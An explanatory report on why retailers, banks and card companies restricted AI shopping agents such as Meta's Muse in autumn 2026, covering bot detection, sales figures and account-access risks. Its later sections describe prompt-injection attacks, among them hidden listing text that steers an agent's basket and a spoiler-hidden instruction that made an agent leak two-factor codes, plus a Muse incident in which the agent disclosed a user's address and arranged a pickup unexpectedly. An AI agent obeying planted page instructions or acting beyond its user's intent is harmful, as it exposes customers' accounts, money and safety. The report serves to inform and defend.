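# Why retailers blocked AI shopping agents before Black Friday 2026: the security and fraud arguments

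## What is an AI shopping agent, and how can a website recognise one?

An AI shopping agent is software that searches and compares products on websites for a user and can also place the order. Unlike a chatbot that can only recommend a kettle, an agent can open the shop's page, fill in the delivery form and pay for it. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) explains that an agent carries out a job like an ordinary computer program, but because it works with a large language model, it can look up what it needs along the way and finish without step-by-step instructions.

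AI shopping agents had been available since 2025, but they reached a mass public in September 2026, when Meta launched one called Muse. That autumn, Amazon and several other companies blocked agents from shopping on their sites, citing security, privacy and fraud. The strength of those reasons depends partly on what an agent does on a shopping site and how much of that the retailer can see.

### One purchase, step by step

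A user who wants new windscreen wipers may send Muse a text message asking for "wipers for my car". The agent then has to work out the model, the price limit and the delivery date, or ask the user, which agents often fail to do. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes a trial in which the card network Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Many misread what the shopper wanted or did not know which questions to ask, such as whether the television had to suit video games.

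Muse then searches for products using a browser on its own computer, which Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes as a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in the cloud. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It can go to a shop's website, use the search box, open product pages and read the price, stock and reviews, all of which a visitor could do without an account.

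Some shops sell to guests, but others require an account, so the agent needs the customer's credentials. Meta keeps these in secure storage on the virtual machine, so Muse can use a password without seeing it, even if the user typed it into the browser. This makes no difference to the shop, which receives the right password and opens a session. During a session, the shop treats whoever holds the browser's token as the customer, and here an agent controls the browser that holds it.

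The agent puts the wipers in the basket, fills in the address and stops before paying. Stripe, the payments company whose Link wallet Muse uses, says the user has to approve the total in the chat. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse then pays with a method the user has saved in Link. Elsewhere, Link issues a single-use virtual card number for the purchase. In other designs, the customer gives approval earlier. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets an agent pay within limits the customer has set, so the customer may have agreed to a sum of money without having seen the item.

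Finally, the shop confirms the order and the agent reports back. The purchase can also fail. The Chinese news site ifeng reports in *美国AI代理购物迎来“黑五”大考* (2026) that Muse could not complete an order for wipers at the car-parts chain AutoZone and, after 17 hours, advised the user to order from Amazon.

The retailer sees very little of what the user does. The user makes the request and approves the total in Meta's chat window. The retailer receives a series of page requests, a correct password and a valid card number, and it would receive much the same if the user had approved nothing.

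### Four kinds of automated visitor

Reports about "AI traffic" often run together four things that behave very differently in a shop.

| Type | Where it runs | What it does in the shop | Does the retailer have to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Its operator's servers | Collects pages in bulk, for a search index, a price comparison or an AI model's training data | No |
| Agent driving a browser on the user's device | The user's own computer or phone | Clicks through the shop's pages for one customer, and may sign in and buy | No |
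| Agent driving a browser in the developer's cloud | A data centre | The same, from a distance | No |
| Agreed checkout connection | Between the AI company's systems and the retailer's | Sends the order as structured data through a channel the retailer has opened | Yes |

The last column matters most for the dispute. *Agentic Commerce* (2026), a survey of the field by the investment firm Activant Capital, explains that developers build browser agents, even though direct connections are faster and more reliable, because an agent with a browser can try to buy from any site it can load without waiting for the retailer to provide a connection. Retailers have opened some direct connections. Target's customers can fill a basket inside ChatGPT, and Walmart has a partnership with Google. Many retailers also run their own assistants, such as Walmart's Sparky, which they have no reason to block.

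Five products come up repeatedly in the events of autumn 2026. Comet, which the search company Perplexity launched in July 2025, is a web browser with a built-in agent that acts on the user's own device. Meta's Muse, launched in the United States on 8 September 2026, operates a browser in Meta's cloud. The user can see that browser at work (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). OpenAI announced Dots, a set of personal assistant agents meant to rival Muse, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 (photograph caption in Bisaha, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*, 2026). Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Instinct, from a startup (Faisal, *Meta's Muse Took 51% of AI-Agent Shopping Orders Last Week*, 2026), both place orders through shops' ordinary pages.

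The classification of Grok and Instinct is based on *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by the fraud-prevention company Forter of the orders that agents place with merchants for which it screens purchases. Forter separates agents that operate store pages from agents that use an agreed checkout. It does not separate browsers on the user's device from browsers in the cloud, so Grok and Instinct could be either, and it does not list Dots separately. The count includes two OpenAI products. ChatGPT buys through a checkout protocol that OpenAI promotes, while ChatGPT Agent clicks through the shop's pages, so a retailer that partners with OpenAI on checkout can also receive uninvited visits from its agent.

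The mix also changed quickly in Forter's count. In the week of 7 September 2026, agents operating store pages placed 15% of the agent orders on its network, and the rest came through agreed protocols that retailers had arranged to use. In the week of 23 November, 80% came from agents operating store pages, which they can do without any arrangement with the retailer. Muse alone placed 53% of agent orders in the seven days to 29 November, with Grok at 19% and ChatGPT's protocol checkout at 18%. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, about two weeks after its launch, so the count may miss Muse's earliest orders, but the shift towards store pages is still clear.

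### How sites detect and stop automation

The oldest method relies on software identifying itself. Every browser and crawler sends a short identifying text with each request, and a well-behaved crawler includes its own name. A site can refuse requests under that name or include it in robots.txt, a plain file that lists automated visitors and the parts of the site they should stay out of. A program that ignores the file still gets the pages unless the server blocks it, and any program can send the same identifying text as an ordinary Chrome browser. The robots.txt convention was also developed for crawlers, so it is poorly suited to an agent that opens four pages because one customer wants wipers.

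Network addresses are harder to fake. A request from a home broadband line looks different from one sent from a data centre, and few people shop from data centres. A site can therefore recognise an agent that runs in the developer's cloud, provided that it can work out which addresses the developer uses and the developer does not route its traffic through somebody else's. This method does not work for an agent on the user's device, because its requests come from the customer's own connection.

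Sites also monitor how visitors behave. Simple automation fills in a form in a fraction of a second, requests pages at a steady rate and hardly moves the pointer. Detection software scores these signs, along with technical traces that a remotely controlled browser can leave, and the site may slow down, challenge or refuse a visitor with a bad score. An agent built on a language model is less regular and looks more like a person, because it opens a page, pauses while the model processes it, and then clicks one thing.

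The usual challenge is a Captcha, a test that is easy for people and used to be hard for software, such as picking out the photographs with a bus in them. Current AI models can recognise objects in photographs. If an agent still fails the test, the user of a cloud browser may be able to step in. Muse's users can see its browser and type passwords into it, so presumably they can also solve a Captcha there, and the site would then admit the agent because a person had passed the test.

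A retailer can also use its conditions of use to ban customers from sending agents, or to require agents to identify themselves. These terms don't stop pages from loading, but they give the retailer grounds for closing an account or going to court.

These measures can act at different points in the purchase, so "blocked" in a headline can refer to browsing, sign-in or checkout. Refusing a cloud provider's IP addresses stops agents that run there from browsing the site. A challenge on the login page stops sign-in but leaves the product pages open, and a check only at payment stops checkout.

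An agent running in the customer's own browser is the hardest to recognise. It has the same software, home internet address and stored cookies (the small files by which a shop recognises a returning browser) as the customer, and it may use a session the customer has already opened. The customer can also choose the wipers and leave the form to the agent, so no measurement will cleanly classify the whole session as human or machine. Jerome Segura, who heads threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, said before the 2025 season in Enterprise Security Tech's *AI Agents Are Shopping for Us* that the challenge was telling legitimate agents from malicious automation designed to look like them, rather than stopping bots.

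Sites therefore make errors in both directions. Parvez (2026), in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web*, notes that sites block some agents because they mistake them for scrapers, the programs that copy a site's prices and reviews. Forter warns merchants that challenging every automated browser will drive away paying customers on the busiest days of the year, and advises them to judge the identity and intent behind each order. Forter has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells that kind of assessment, but the problem it describes is real, since a rule written to block scrapers cannot distinguish them from an agent sent to buy something. An agent could remove the doubt by signing its requests cryptographically, but only if its developer chooses to do so.

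### How much agents buy

The figures from the 2026 holiday season measure three things: people who click through to a shop from an AI service, visits that agents make themselves, and purchases that agents complete. The terms used for them are easy to confuse. For example, Forter's *Everything we know about Cyber Month*, on the 2025 season, uses "agentic referrals" for visits that reach a shop through a chatbot, even though a person is doing the shopping.

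Adobe's widely quoted figures on AI traffic count referrals, which are visits that come from links inside AI tools (Faisal, 2026, *AI Tools Are Driving Black Friday Shopping*). The software company, which tracks spending across US retail sites, recorded $7.1 billion of online sales on Thanksgiving Day, up 10.4% on the year before, while traffic from AI services doubled. On Black Friday, sales reached $13.1 billion, up 11%, and traffic from AI chat services and AI browsers also doubled, according to *美国黑五消费* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) reported a rise of more than 150%, based on early Adobe data. The growth starts from a low base, as AI assistants account for under 1% of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis cited by Wahba, which the consultancy Bain & Company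 based on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb.

Visits by agents themselves also rose steeply. *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the retail software company commercetools, traffic from shopping agents on its platform quadrupled month on month in the Black Friday period. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) summarises data from the security firm HUMAN Security, in which most agent requests went to product and search pages rather than to checkout. A year earlier, HUMAN Security reported that 83.3% of agent activity over the Black Friday weekend was on product and search pages, and just over 2% was attempts to pay. A retailer that stops agents from browsing therefore turns away far more traffic than one that stops them only at checkout.

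Completed purchases are the smallest number. Agents make 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value, according to ifeng; Huxiu gives the same figures and lists them under Forter's data in its summary. By these percentages, an agent's order is worth about half the average order. But in the order values Forter publishes, agents' orders are larger, at $218 this season against $98 for a direct purchase. The two comparisons cannot both be true of the same set of shops. ifeng presents the percentages as global, while Forter's order values cover its own clients, where travel bookings, at $509 each, raise the agents' average, so neither set of figures gives a retailer much idea of what agents would spend in its own shop. Bain forecasts that agentic commerce could reach $300 billion to $500 billion in the United States by 2030. That forecast covers more than the 0.4% does, because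 it includes sales that agents only start or influence, as Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports.

Meta has published the most about a single agent. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), held on 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse and about 25% of them used it on any given day. He also said that more than a quarter of the people using Muse shopped with it, spending an average of over $200 per purchase. The number of people who have set up an agent is only a rough measure of how many use it. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from a few weeks after the launch, when a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one instruction a week. If Zuckerberg meant a quarter of everyone who had set up Muse, about 2.5 million people shopped with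 it, but the number is far lower if he meant a quarter of active users.

Stripe's count for the holiday weekend supports the lower estimate. The company recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to the New York Times. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) compares that figure with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days of 2025, of which it is about 0.05%. At $200 an order, $20 million is about 100,000 purchases across all the agents whose payments Stripe handles. A retailer that blocked agents in November gave up very little revenue. It also had very little experience with agents to judge them by, because most of these orders were only days or weeks old and a cardholder can take weeks to dispute a payment.

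## Who blocked agents before Black Friday 2026, and what reasons did they give?

The best-documented block of the season is Amazon's block of Muse, the agent Meta launched on 8 September. Deutscher (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*, reports more than 730,000 downloads within five days, and by 18 September Muse was the most popular free app on Apple's App Store. Amazon asked Meta to remove the store from the assistant entirely, according to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Meta refused, apparently more than once, since MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) refers to "denied requests".

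Amazon then blocked Muse itself on Sunday 20 September, 12 days after the launch, and notified users late that evening. *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (Kitson, 2026) quotes the automatic message that anyone who sent the agent to Amazon now received. Amazon objected to "continued access by an unauthorised AI agent" as a violation of terms, called its Conditions of Use, that its customers "have agreed to". In that sentence, Amazon relied on its contract with the customer and mentioned no danger. It gave its security and privacy reasons to journalists.

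Accounts differ on how much Amazon's block covered. International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026) describes a block on purchases, while Deutscher writes that Muse lost access to the whole marketplace. Apetrei's *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (2026) describes Amazon's policy in November as a ban on both browsing and shopping by outside agents. The wider description is probably right, because Amazon had wanted its whole store out of Muse, not just the checkout.

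### Amazon's complaints and Meta's position

Amazon's main complaint was that nobody had asked its permission. It told reporters that apps that buy from other businesses for a customer should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". It compared them with food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which in its view already do this with restaurants and airlines. On this argument, Amazon does not have to show that Muse is dangerous, because even a perfectly secure agent would need the shop's consent. Meta evidently disagreed, since it would not remove Amazon's store from Muse.

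The comparison with travel agencies is imperfect because an agency sells an airline's seats to its own customers, whereas Muse acts for a person who already has an Amazon account and could place the same order by hand. But that person also accepted Amazon's terms when opening the account, which is presumably why Amazon's message to users relied on those terms. Amazon had already sued Perplexity in a similar dispute over the Comet browser.

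Amazon also complained that Muse does not identify itself. Amazon's terms require agents to include identifying text in their page requests, and Amazon says Muse makes purchases without doing so. Unlike the complaint about permission, this is a factual claim that could be checked against Amazon's server logs. Deutscher reports no denial from Meta.

Amazon must have recognised Muse anyway to block it, perhaps by the network addresses of Meta's cloud. The missing text is therefore less serious for Muse than for agents on a customer's own device. If a customer reports an order they never placed, the retailer needs to find out whether a person, the customer's agent or a thief was using the account, which is harder when the agent looks like an ordinary browser.

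Amazon's privacy complaint is that, after sign-in, Muse can open a user's account pages and purchase history if the user asks it to. GeekWire reported, as Deutscher quotes it, that Amazon thinks this "amounts to an undisclosed third party moving through customer accounts". The agent is undisclosed only to Amazon, since the customer asked it to open those pages.

Meta's assurances are about different data. It says that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details. Deutscher attributes this partly to a second agent, Sentinel, which specialises in security. Sentinel reviews sensitive actions such as purchases and stops Muse from directly accessing card numbers and credentials. Even if this works as Meta intends, Muse can still read several years of orders once the account page is open, so Amazon and Meta can both be right.

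Deutscher notes that Meta could in theory access the data inside each user's virtual machine, though Deutscher does not report that it did. Meta was testing a replacement, Muse Confidential VM, that is meant to make such access impossible, but only a limited number of users had it, and the release was planned for later in 2026. So when Amazon imposed the block, a customer who sent Muse through their order history was putting that history on computers that Meta could technically read. The companies seem to agree on these facts but dispute whether the customer's permission is enough to allow this.

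Bishop summarises Amazon's concerns as security, privacy and transparency. Transparency corresponds to the missing identification and privacy to the purchase history, but security is harder to match to a specific complaint. The reasons Deutscher reports from Amazon include no stolen account or fraudulent order traced to Muse. Amazon was therefore describing a risk it expected rather than harm it had found, though Muse had been available for less than two weeks and a company is entitled to act before the first theft.

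### How the press explained the block

Some coverage made Amazon sound more alarmed than its quoted statements do. The next day, *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* (Fielding, 2026) summarised the company's position as a claim that Muse was a safety risk. That is a fair summary of the security concern Bishop mentions, but it leaves out authorisation, openness and the right not to take part, which Amazon's quoted statements are mostly about.

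Other reporters saw a contest over customers. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, contrasted Amazon's ban on Muse with the welcome it received from Shopify, which runs online stores for other merchants, and saw the start of a conflict over how people spend money online. Kitson described AI developers competing for access to popular shopping sites. By December, after Walmart had agreed to admit outside agents under its own rules, International Business Times considered the main difference between Amazon and Walmart to be who controls the agent.

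These accounts are closer to Amazon's own language, since a company that insists on deciding whether to "participate" is asking for control. But they can make the security reasons look like a pretext, and the complaint about purchase histories is too specific for that, because it describes something Muse could do. Bishop's report cited both the stated concerns and the wider fight over the customer relationship, and Amazon's statements are consistent with both.

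### Grok Bot, Dots and Instinct

Muse had trouble on Amazon, and in October The Verge reported that users of Grok, Dots and Instinct were also finding that their agents could not use the site. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) reprints part of that report. Elon Musk of xAI replied that maybe he "should start a competitor to Amazon".

The evidence for these blocks is weaker than the evidence for the Muse block. The Verge links to users' posts on X, and a user whose agent fails on a website can't easily tell a deliberate block from a Captcha or a mistake by the agent. Amazon's policy makes a deliberate block the more likely explanation. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) had already reported in its headline that the company planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

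Amazon had earlier changed its robots.txt file to exclude two OpenAI programs, according to eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. ChatGPT-User fetches live pages to answer a user's question, and OAI-SearchBot collects pages for OpenAI's search engine. The robots.txt change was only a request, whereas Amazon's message to Muse users came with an actual refusal.

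If Amazon did turn away all four shopping agents, a flaw in Muse can hardly be the whole reason, because the agents come from four developers and Meta has its own way of handling passwords and purchase approval. Amazon would be applying a general rule against outside agents that lack its permission. That rule would be consistent with its argument about participation, but also with a belief that no outside agent is safe enough yet.

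### What other companies blocked

eBay's case is the most instructive after Amazon's, because its written rule, its spokesperson's explanation and its users' experience do not quite match. The company had changed its user agreement to prohibit "buy-for-me agents" and "LLM-driven bots" that place orders without human review, as Apetrei reports the clause. (An LLM is a large language model.) The rule is about ordering, so Muse could go on browsing eBay for some time afterwards.

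One user had Muse compile a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay, with links, prices, shipping details and notes on condition. After several weeks, Muse could no longer retrieve any listings and reported that eBay had blocked it. The Verge tried other searches and found that Muse sometimes sent users to outside sites that mirrored eBay's listings. Muse's access to eBay was still inconsistent on 12 November.

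eBay's spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, would not say whether the company had introduced new limits. She said it had restricted agents in some cases, including for unauthorised scraping and for training AI on its data. After The Verge published its report she added that there was no blanket ban, and that eBay permits AI search, discovery and some navigation with an agent's help. The company never explained why Muse lost access, and Meta declined to comment.

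The objection to scraping may explain what happened to the watch digest, though eBay did not give that explanation. A program that returns every day to copy links and prices behaves much like a scraper, even if it does so for one person. The ban on orders without human review doesn't explain it, because that user's agent was not ordering anything. When Muse does make a purchase, it normally stops for the user's approval before it pays, so such an order might satisfy eBay's requirement of human review.

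The other cases are less well documented, and the table gives a reason only where a company reportedly stated one. The last five rows list non-retailers for comparison.

| Company | What it blocks | Reason stated | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | Orders without human review; scraping when detected; Muse's browsing, inconsistently | Unauthorised scraping and AI training; none for Muse's loss of access | User agreement for orders; spokesperson for scraping |
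| Kohl's | Some agent functions, not specified | None reported | ifeng reports only the restriction |
| Target | Browsing, in some instances | None reported | Apetrei reports only the restriction |
| The RealReal | Not specified; it updated its bot system after a report about Muse | None reported | Apetrei reports only the update |
| United Airlines (airline, not a retailer) | Some agent functions, not specified | None reported | ifeng reports only the restriction |
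| Delta Air Lines (airline, not a retailer) | Ticket bookings for users | None reported | Slashdot reports only the restriction |
| Yelp (review site, not a retailer) | Agents that do not pay for its data | Access requires a paid data licence | Statement to TechCrunch |
| JPMorgan Chase (bank, not a retailer) | Access to customers' accounts | Security concerns | Confirmed by the bank |
| Charles Schwab (broker, not a retailer) | Access to customers' accounts | Security concerns | Confirmed by the broker |

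The RealReal, which sells secondhand designer goods on consignment, is the only retailer in the table with a specific problem on record. The Verge found in October that Muse could hold an item by repeatedly adding it to a user's cart. The RealReal updated its bot system after the report. The report may have prompted the update, but Apetrei does not quote the company saying so.

Target blocks some browsing by outside agents, but it sells through ChatGPT and had also agreed to work with Google's Gemini. In April, Parisi (2026) reported that Target had warned consumers about the Gemini partnership before it began, so the company had reservations even about an agent it had approved.

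The two companies in the table that cited security are a bank and a broker. Their case is easier to make because someone who controls a customer's session there may be able to move the customer's savings. Among the retailers in the table, eBay cited scraping and AI training, and no reason is reported for the others. Parisi found that fashion retailers were worried about fraud and security, as well as reliability and lost advertising revenue, but no retailer in the table is reported to have cited fraud for its block. The public security argument for blocking shopping agents therefore comes mostly from Amazon.

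### Blocks that nobody chose

A site can also block an agent by mistake. Parvez distinguishes these mistakes from blocks made for security reasons and from manual blocks by particular companies. Only a deliberate block is evidence of what a retailer thinks about agents.

Accidental blocks were common before Muse existed. When OpenAI and Google released agents that drive a browser, many websites treated them as bots and blocked them, The Information reported. *Retailers risk losing customers as AI shopping agents arrive* (Muscat, 2025) reports that the AI consultancy Time Under Tension tested 11 major Australian retailers in November 2025 and found that some were inadvertently blocking their own customers' agents. The sample is small, and a consultancy that sells advice on AI benefits from finding retailers unprepared, but the result is what one would expect from bot detection designed before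 such agents were released.

Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) reports that Matt Maher, who runs the research and development firm M7 Innovations, made a similar distinction at a conference in June 2026. He listed security protocols and retailers' policies against outside agents as separate obstacles to a purchase, along with a lack of common standards. A shop with no policy on agents may still have a login page that stops them.

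Human Forward tested 200 websites and found that about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not allow AI assistants to complete a purchase, according to the Chinese site ifeng, which took the figure from The Next Web. Ifeng does not explain which agents Human Forward used, how it counted a refusal or whether Human Forward sells anything to retailers or AI companies. Because the figure covers completed purchases, a shop that lets agents browse freely and stops them only at payment would be counted with those that block agents entirely.

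Human Forward's count also does not show why a purchase failed. The cause could be a written ban, a Captcha aimed at ticket touts or the agent's own error. Agents often fail even when retailers don't block them. In Visa's trial, 42.8% of the runs were unsuccessful, although the test did not include real payment. The count is therefore not evidence that half of America's big retailers had examined shopping agents and judged them unsafe.

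For many sites, the only evidence of blocking is that an agent used to work and then stopped. In October, users reported this about the car-sales site Cars.com and the rail company Amtrak, and The Verge suggested that more companies could be blocking agents quietly. A sudden loss of access suggests that somebody changed something, perhaps the company itself or perhaps a bot-detection supplier that adjusted its scoring for every client at once.

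## What can go wrong when an agent signs in to a customer's account?

An agent signed in to a customer's shop account can use almost everything in it, even if it has never seen the password. The agent may misread its task, text on a web page may mislead it, or a thief may steal its access. Researchers have demonstrated attacks on agents, including Muse, though none described here robbed a retailer's customer.

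### Four ways into an account

The customer can type the password into the agent's browser or let a password vault fill it in. An agent can also use a session the customer has already opened, or the shop can issue the agent a token with limited permissions.

| How the agent gets in | Who could see the secret | What the agent can reach | How the access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer types the password into a browser in the AI company's cloud | The AI company's computer and the shop | The whole signed-in account | The session expires, or the customer clears the shop's data in that browser |
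| A password vault fills it in | The vault and the shop | The whole signed-in account | The vault's permission lapses, but the shop's session lasts until it expires or someone signs out |
| The agent uses an open session | Nobody needs the password; the browser holds the session token | The whole signed-in account, and perhaps other open accounts | The customer signs out or disconnects the agent |
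| The shop issues a limited token | Whoever holds the token; the password stays out of it | Only what the token allows | The shop cancels the token |

ChatGPT's cloud browser has let users enter passwords since 25 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent pauses at the sign-in page and the user gets a secure form, which a second AI model has checked for signs of phishing. The form sends the password to the remote browser. The model does not receive the password and ChatGPT does not store it, but OpenAI's computer has to handle it long enough to pass it to the shop.

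The session then remains available for later tasks on a computer at OpenAI, as Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out. Users can sign the agent out by clearing the shop's data in ChatGPT's settings. That deletes the session token from the browser, but a copy somebody had already made might still work until the shop ended the session.

A password manager can keep the password out of the AI company's systems. 1Password, for example, can sign Anthropic's Claude in to websites from the user's Mac. Claude asks for a login, and the user approves the request in 1Password's app. Claude then stops reading the page while 1Password's browser extension fills in and submits the form. If the sign-in fails, the extension erases what it entered before Claude resumes reading. The extension fills in a login only on a site whose address matches the saved one,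 so it should give nothing to an imitation shop.

1Password discards its copy of the login when the agent finishes, or after nine hours at most. This limits how long the extension can keep using the login, but not the session at the shop, which may last for weeks.

OpenAI's dots gained a similar ability on 2 December, five days after Black Friday, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). The user approves a saved login once, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires. The protection does not cover passwords the user pastes into the chat.

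An agent doesn't need a password if the customer is already signed in. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension for tasks that require the user's existing profile, cookies and signed-in sessions. This is convenient, but the customer skips the sign-in page, where they might have reconsidered. The same browser may be signed in to the customer's email, where most shops send password resets.

A limited token lets the shop decide what the agent may do. The shop could let the agent fill a basket but not see past orders, and it could cancel the token without making the customer change their password. But the shop has to build support for these tokens first. An agent that has no arrangement with the shop can only sign in as the customer, and it can then do anything the customer can.

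### Why hiding the password does not protect the account

Once a session is open, the shop no longer asks for the password, so hiding it protects only the sign-in.

Meta put considerable work into hiding the password from its agent. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta divides each user's virtual machine into two parts. The agent runs in an isolated compartment with its files and tools, because it will have to process material that nobody has checked. The services that handle credentials and safety run outside that compartment. Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that the agent works with surrogate tokens instead of real passwords and payment details.

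The agent also cannot override Sentinel, which checks that a permission covers everything the agent sends to the outside world. If no permission covers an action, Sentinel asks the user. The request does not pass through the agent's model, so a misled agent cannot reword it to sound harmless.

This design should make it hard to steal a password through Muse. It protects the account less, because the agent has to read the shop's pages to do its job. A shop may show only the last four digits of a saved card, but placing an order takes only a click on that card. Delivery addresses and past purchases appear on the page as ordinary text. 1Password lists this as a risk it accepts, under the heading "The agent acts inside the signed-in session", and leaves the agent's behaviour after sign-in to the agent's developer. Vargas (2026) also noted in *1Password lets Claude inside your accounts without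 handing over the keys* that the protection ends after login.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask before it pays or confirms a booking, and to require users to take over for the most sensitive steps, such as changing a password. These checks cover actions that are hard to reverse or that commit the user to something. Opening an order history does neither, so an agent may do it without asking. Amazon's complaint about Muse and purchase histories concerned this kind of access, which asking before a purchase does not prevent.

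Login sessions are also valuable to thieves. *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* (James, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic automatically signed out some Claude users because malware had apparently collected active login sessions from their PCs. Those sessions were for Claude rather than for shops, but an agent that stays signed in to several shops gives thieves a reason to target the agent's account, since one theft could give access to all of those shop accounts.

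### Prompt injection

Suppose the customer who wants windscreen wipers sends an agent to compare three sets. One seller has added a line to the product description asking AI assistants to put an air freshener in the basket too. The line is in white letters on a white background, so a person would not see it. The agent receives it as text, along with the customer's request, and its model has no fully reliable way to tell which text comes from the customer. The agent may add the air freshener, and to the shop it would look as if the customer wanted one.

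The harm here is a few dollars, and the customer may notice the extra item before approving the total. The potential harm depends on how much the agent can do when it reads the planted text. It can recommend the wrong wipers without signing in, but once signed in it might change the delivery address or copy details from old orders to another website.

Hidden instructions can also come from other sites. An agent comparing prices may read a blog, a forum and two other shops before it returns to the customer's open account. A retailer can search its own reviews and listings for them, but it cannot inspect the rest of the web or tell what else the agent has read. This is a reasonable worry for retailers, because the damage would appear in their customers' accounts no matter who planted the instructions.

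Pupneja, in *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing*, traces the weakness to developers' use of the same model to read a page and decide which actions to take, which lets the page's content steer the actions. Pupneja proposes separating these two tasks and cites a documented case in which researchers hid text behind a Reddit spoiler tag, which covers a comment until a reader clicks on it. The text led a browser agent to give away two-factor authentication codes. An agent that leaks these codes removes the account's protection against someone who has stolen the password.

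Developers do not claim to have solved the problem. Meta designed Muse on the assumption that the agent may be under attack, trained the model to be aware of prompt injection, and runs separate classifiers on its inputs and outputs. Tests before the launch still found injections that occasionally got past these safeguards, according to Mathrubhumi. Meta now offers outsiders up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that succeeds against one user. The size of the reward suggests that Meta considers such attacks possible but hard.

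*OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Account Security Controls* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenAI added two controls to ChatGPT in June 2026, Lockdown Mode and Active Sessions, as part of an effort to curb data theft by prompt injection. OpenAI writes in its guidance on dots that its defences against planted instructions "do not eliminate" the risk.

### What researchers found in Muse, and what happened to a user

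Two disclosures in autumn 2026 concerned Muse itself. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the US National Security Agency, published the first on 21 September, the day after Amazon's block. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that malware already running on a Mac could change an undocumented setting in the Muse app to redirect its dictation traffic, which carried the token that controls the agent. Wardle showed a hijacked Muse session locating a linked iPhone in Barcelona and starting a Bluetooth scan on it. Meta removed the setting within a day.

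This attack required a computer that was already infected and did not use prompt injection. Malware of that kind can often steal shop sessions from an ordinary browser too. Muse increased this existing danger because the attacker could also give orders to an agent that works in the cloud and reaches the user's phone.

*Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a chain of flaws that the security firm NebuSec reported in November. An attacker could exploit them with a single malicious web page to reach a user's private Muse chats. This is closer to the risk retailers face, because comparing prices normally involves visiting unfamiliar pages. A chat with a shopping agent may also reveal what the user buys and where they live. Still, this was a researcher's discovery, and it concerned chats rather than orders.

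Successful demonstrations prove that a weakness exists, but not how often agent visits would end in a hijacked order. A retailer would need to know that rate to weigh a block against lost sales. The rate would also vary between agents and change with every update. Amazon shut out Muse before NebuSec published anything, so it cannot have based that decision on NebuSec's work.

The best-documented mishap with a real user did not involve an attacker. Matt Robb let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, and Robb did not realise that somebody was coming. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Meta was investigating and that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on a permission Robb had already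 given.

Robb's case shows how a broad permission can produce a result the user did not expect, even when every safeguard against thieves works. Robb was a private seller on Meta's own platform, not a retailer's customer, but the same thing could happen at a shop if a customer told an agent to "sort out my returns" and meant only one of them.

### What banks and card companies objected to

Financial companies were more explicit than retailers about agents that sign in as the customer. On Black Friday, 27 November, American Express warned customers that an agent using their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026).

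American Express does accept agents that use another form of access. *The next generation of commerce*, from American Express, sets out a scheme in which cardholders register a card with a verified agent, which then pays with a tokenised credential, a substitute for the card number. The company had specifications for linking accounts and making payments ready in April 2026. *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) describes the first product built on the scheme, which has users check the final basket and confirm each purchase. The notice therefore blocked one form of access while the company was promoting another. This is consistent with a concern about passwords, but it also steers agents towards a system that American Express controls.

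In October, the bank JPMorgan Chase blocked some services through which customers share their logins so that AI agents can move money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents may have gone beyond customers' instructions, but adds that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* refers to agents that entered accounts or attempted transactions in breach of policy. If a bank forbids agents, signing in is itself a breach, so such breaches do not by themselves show that anyone lost money.

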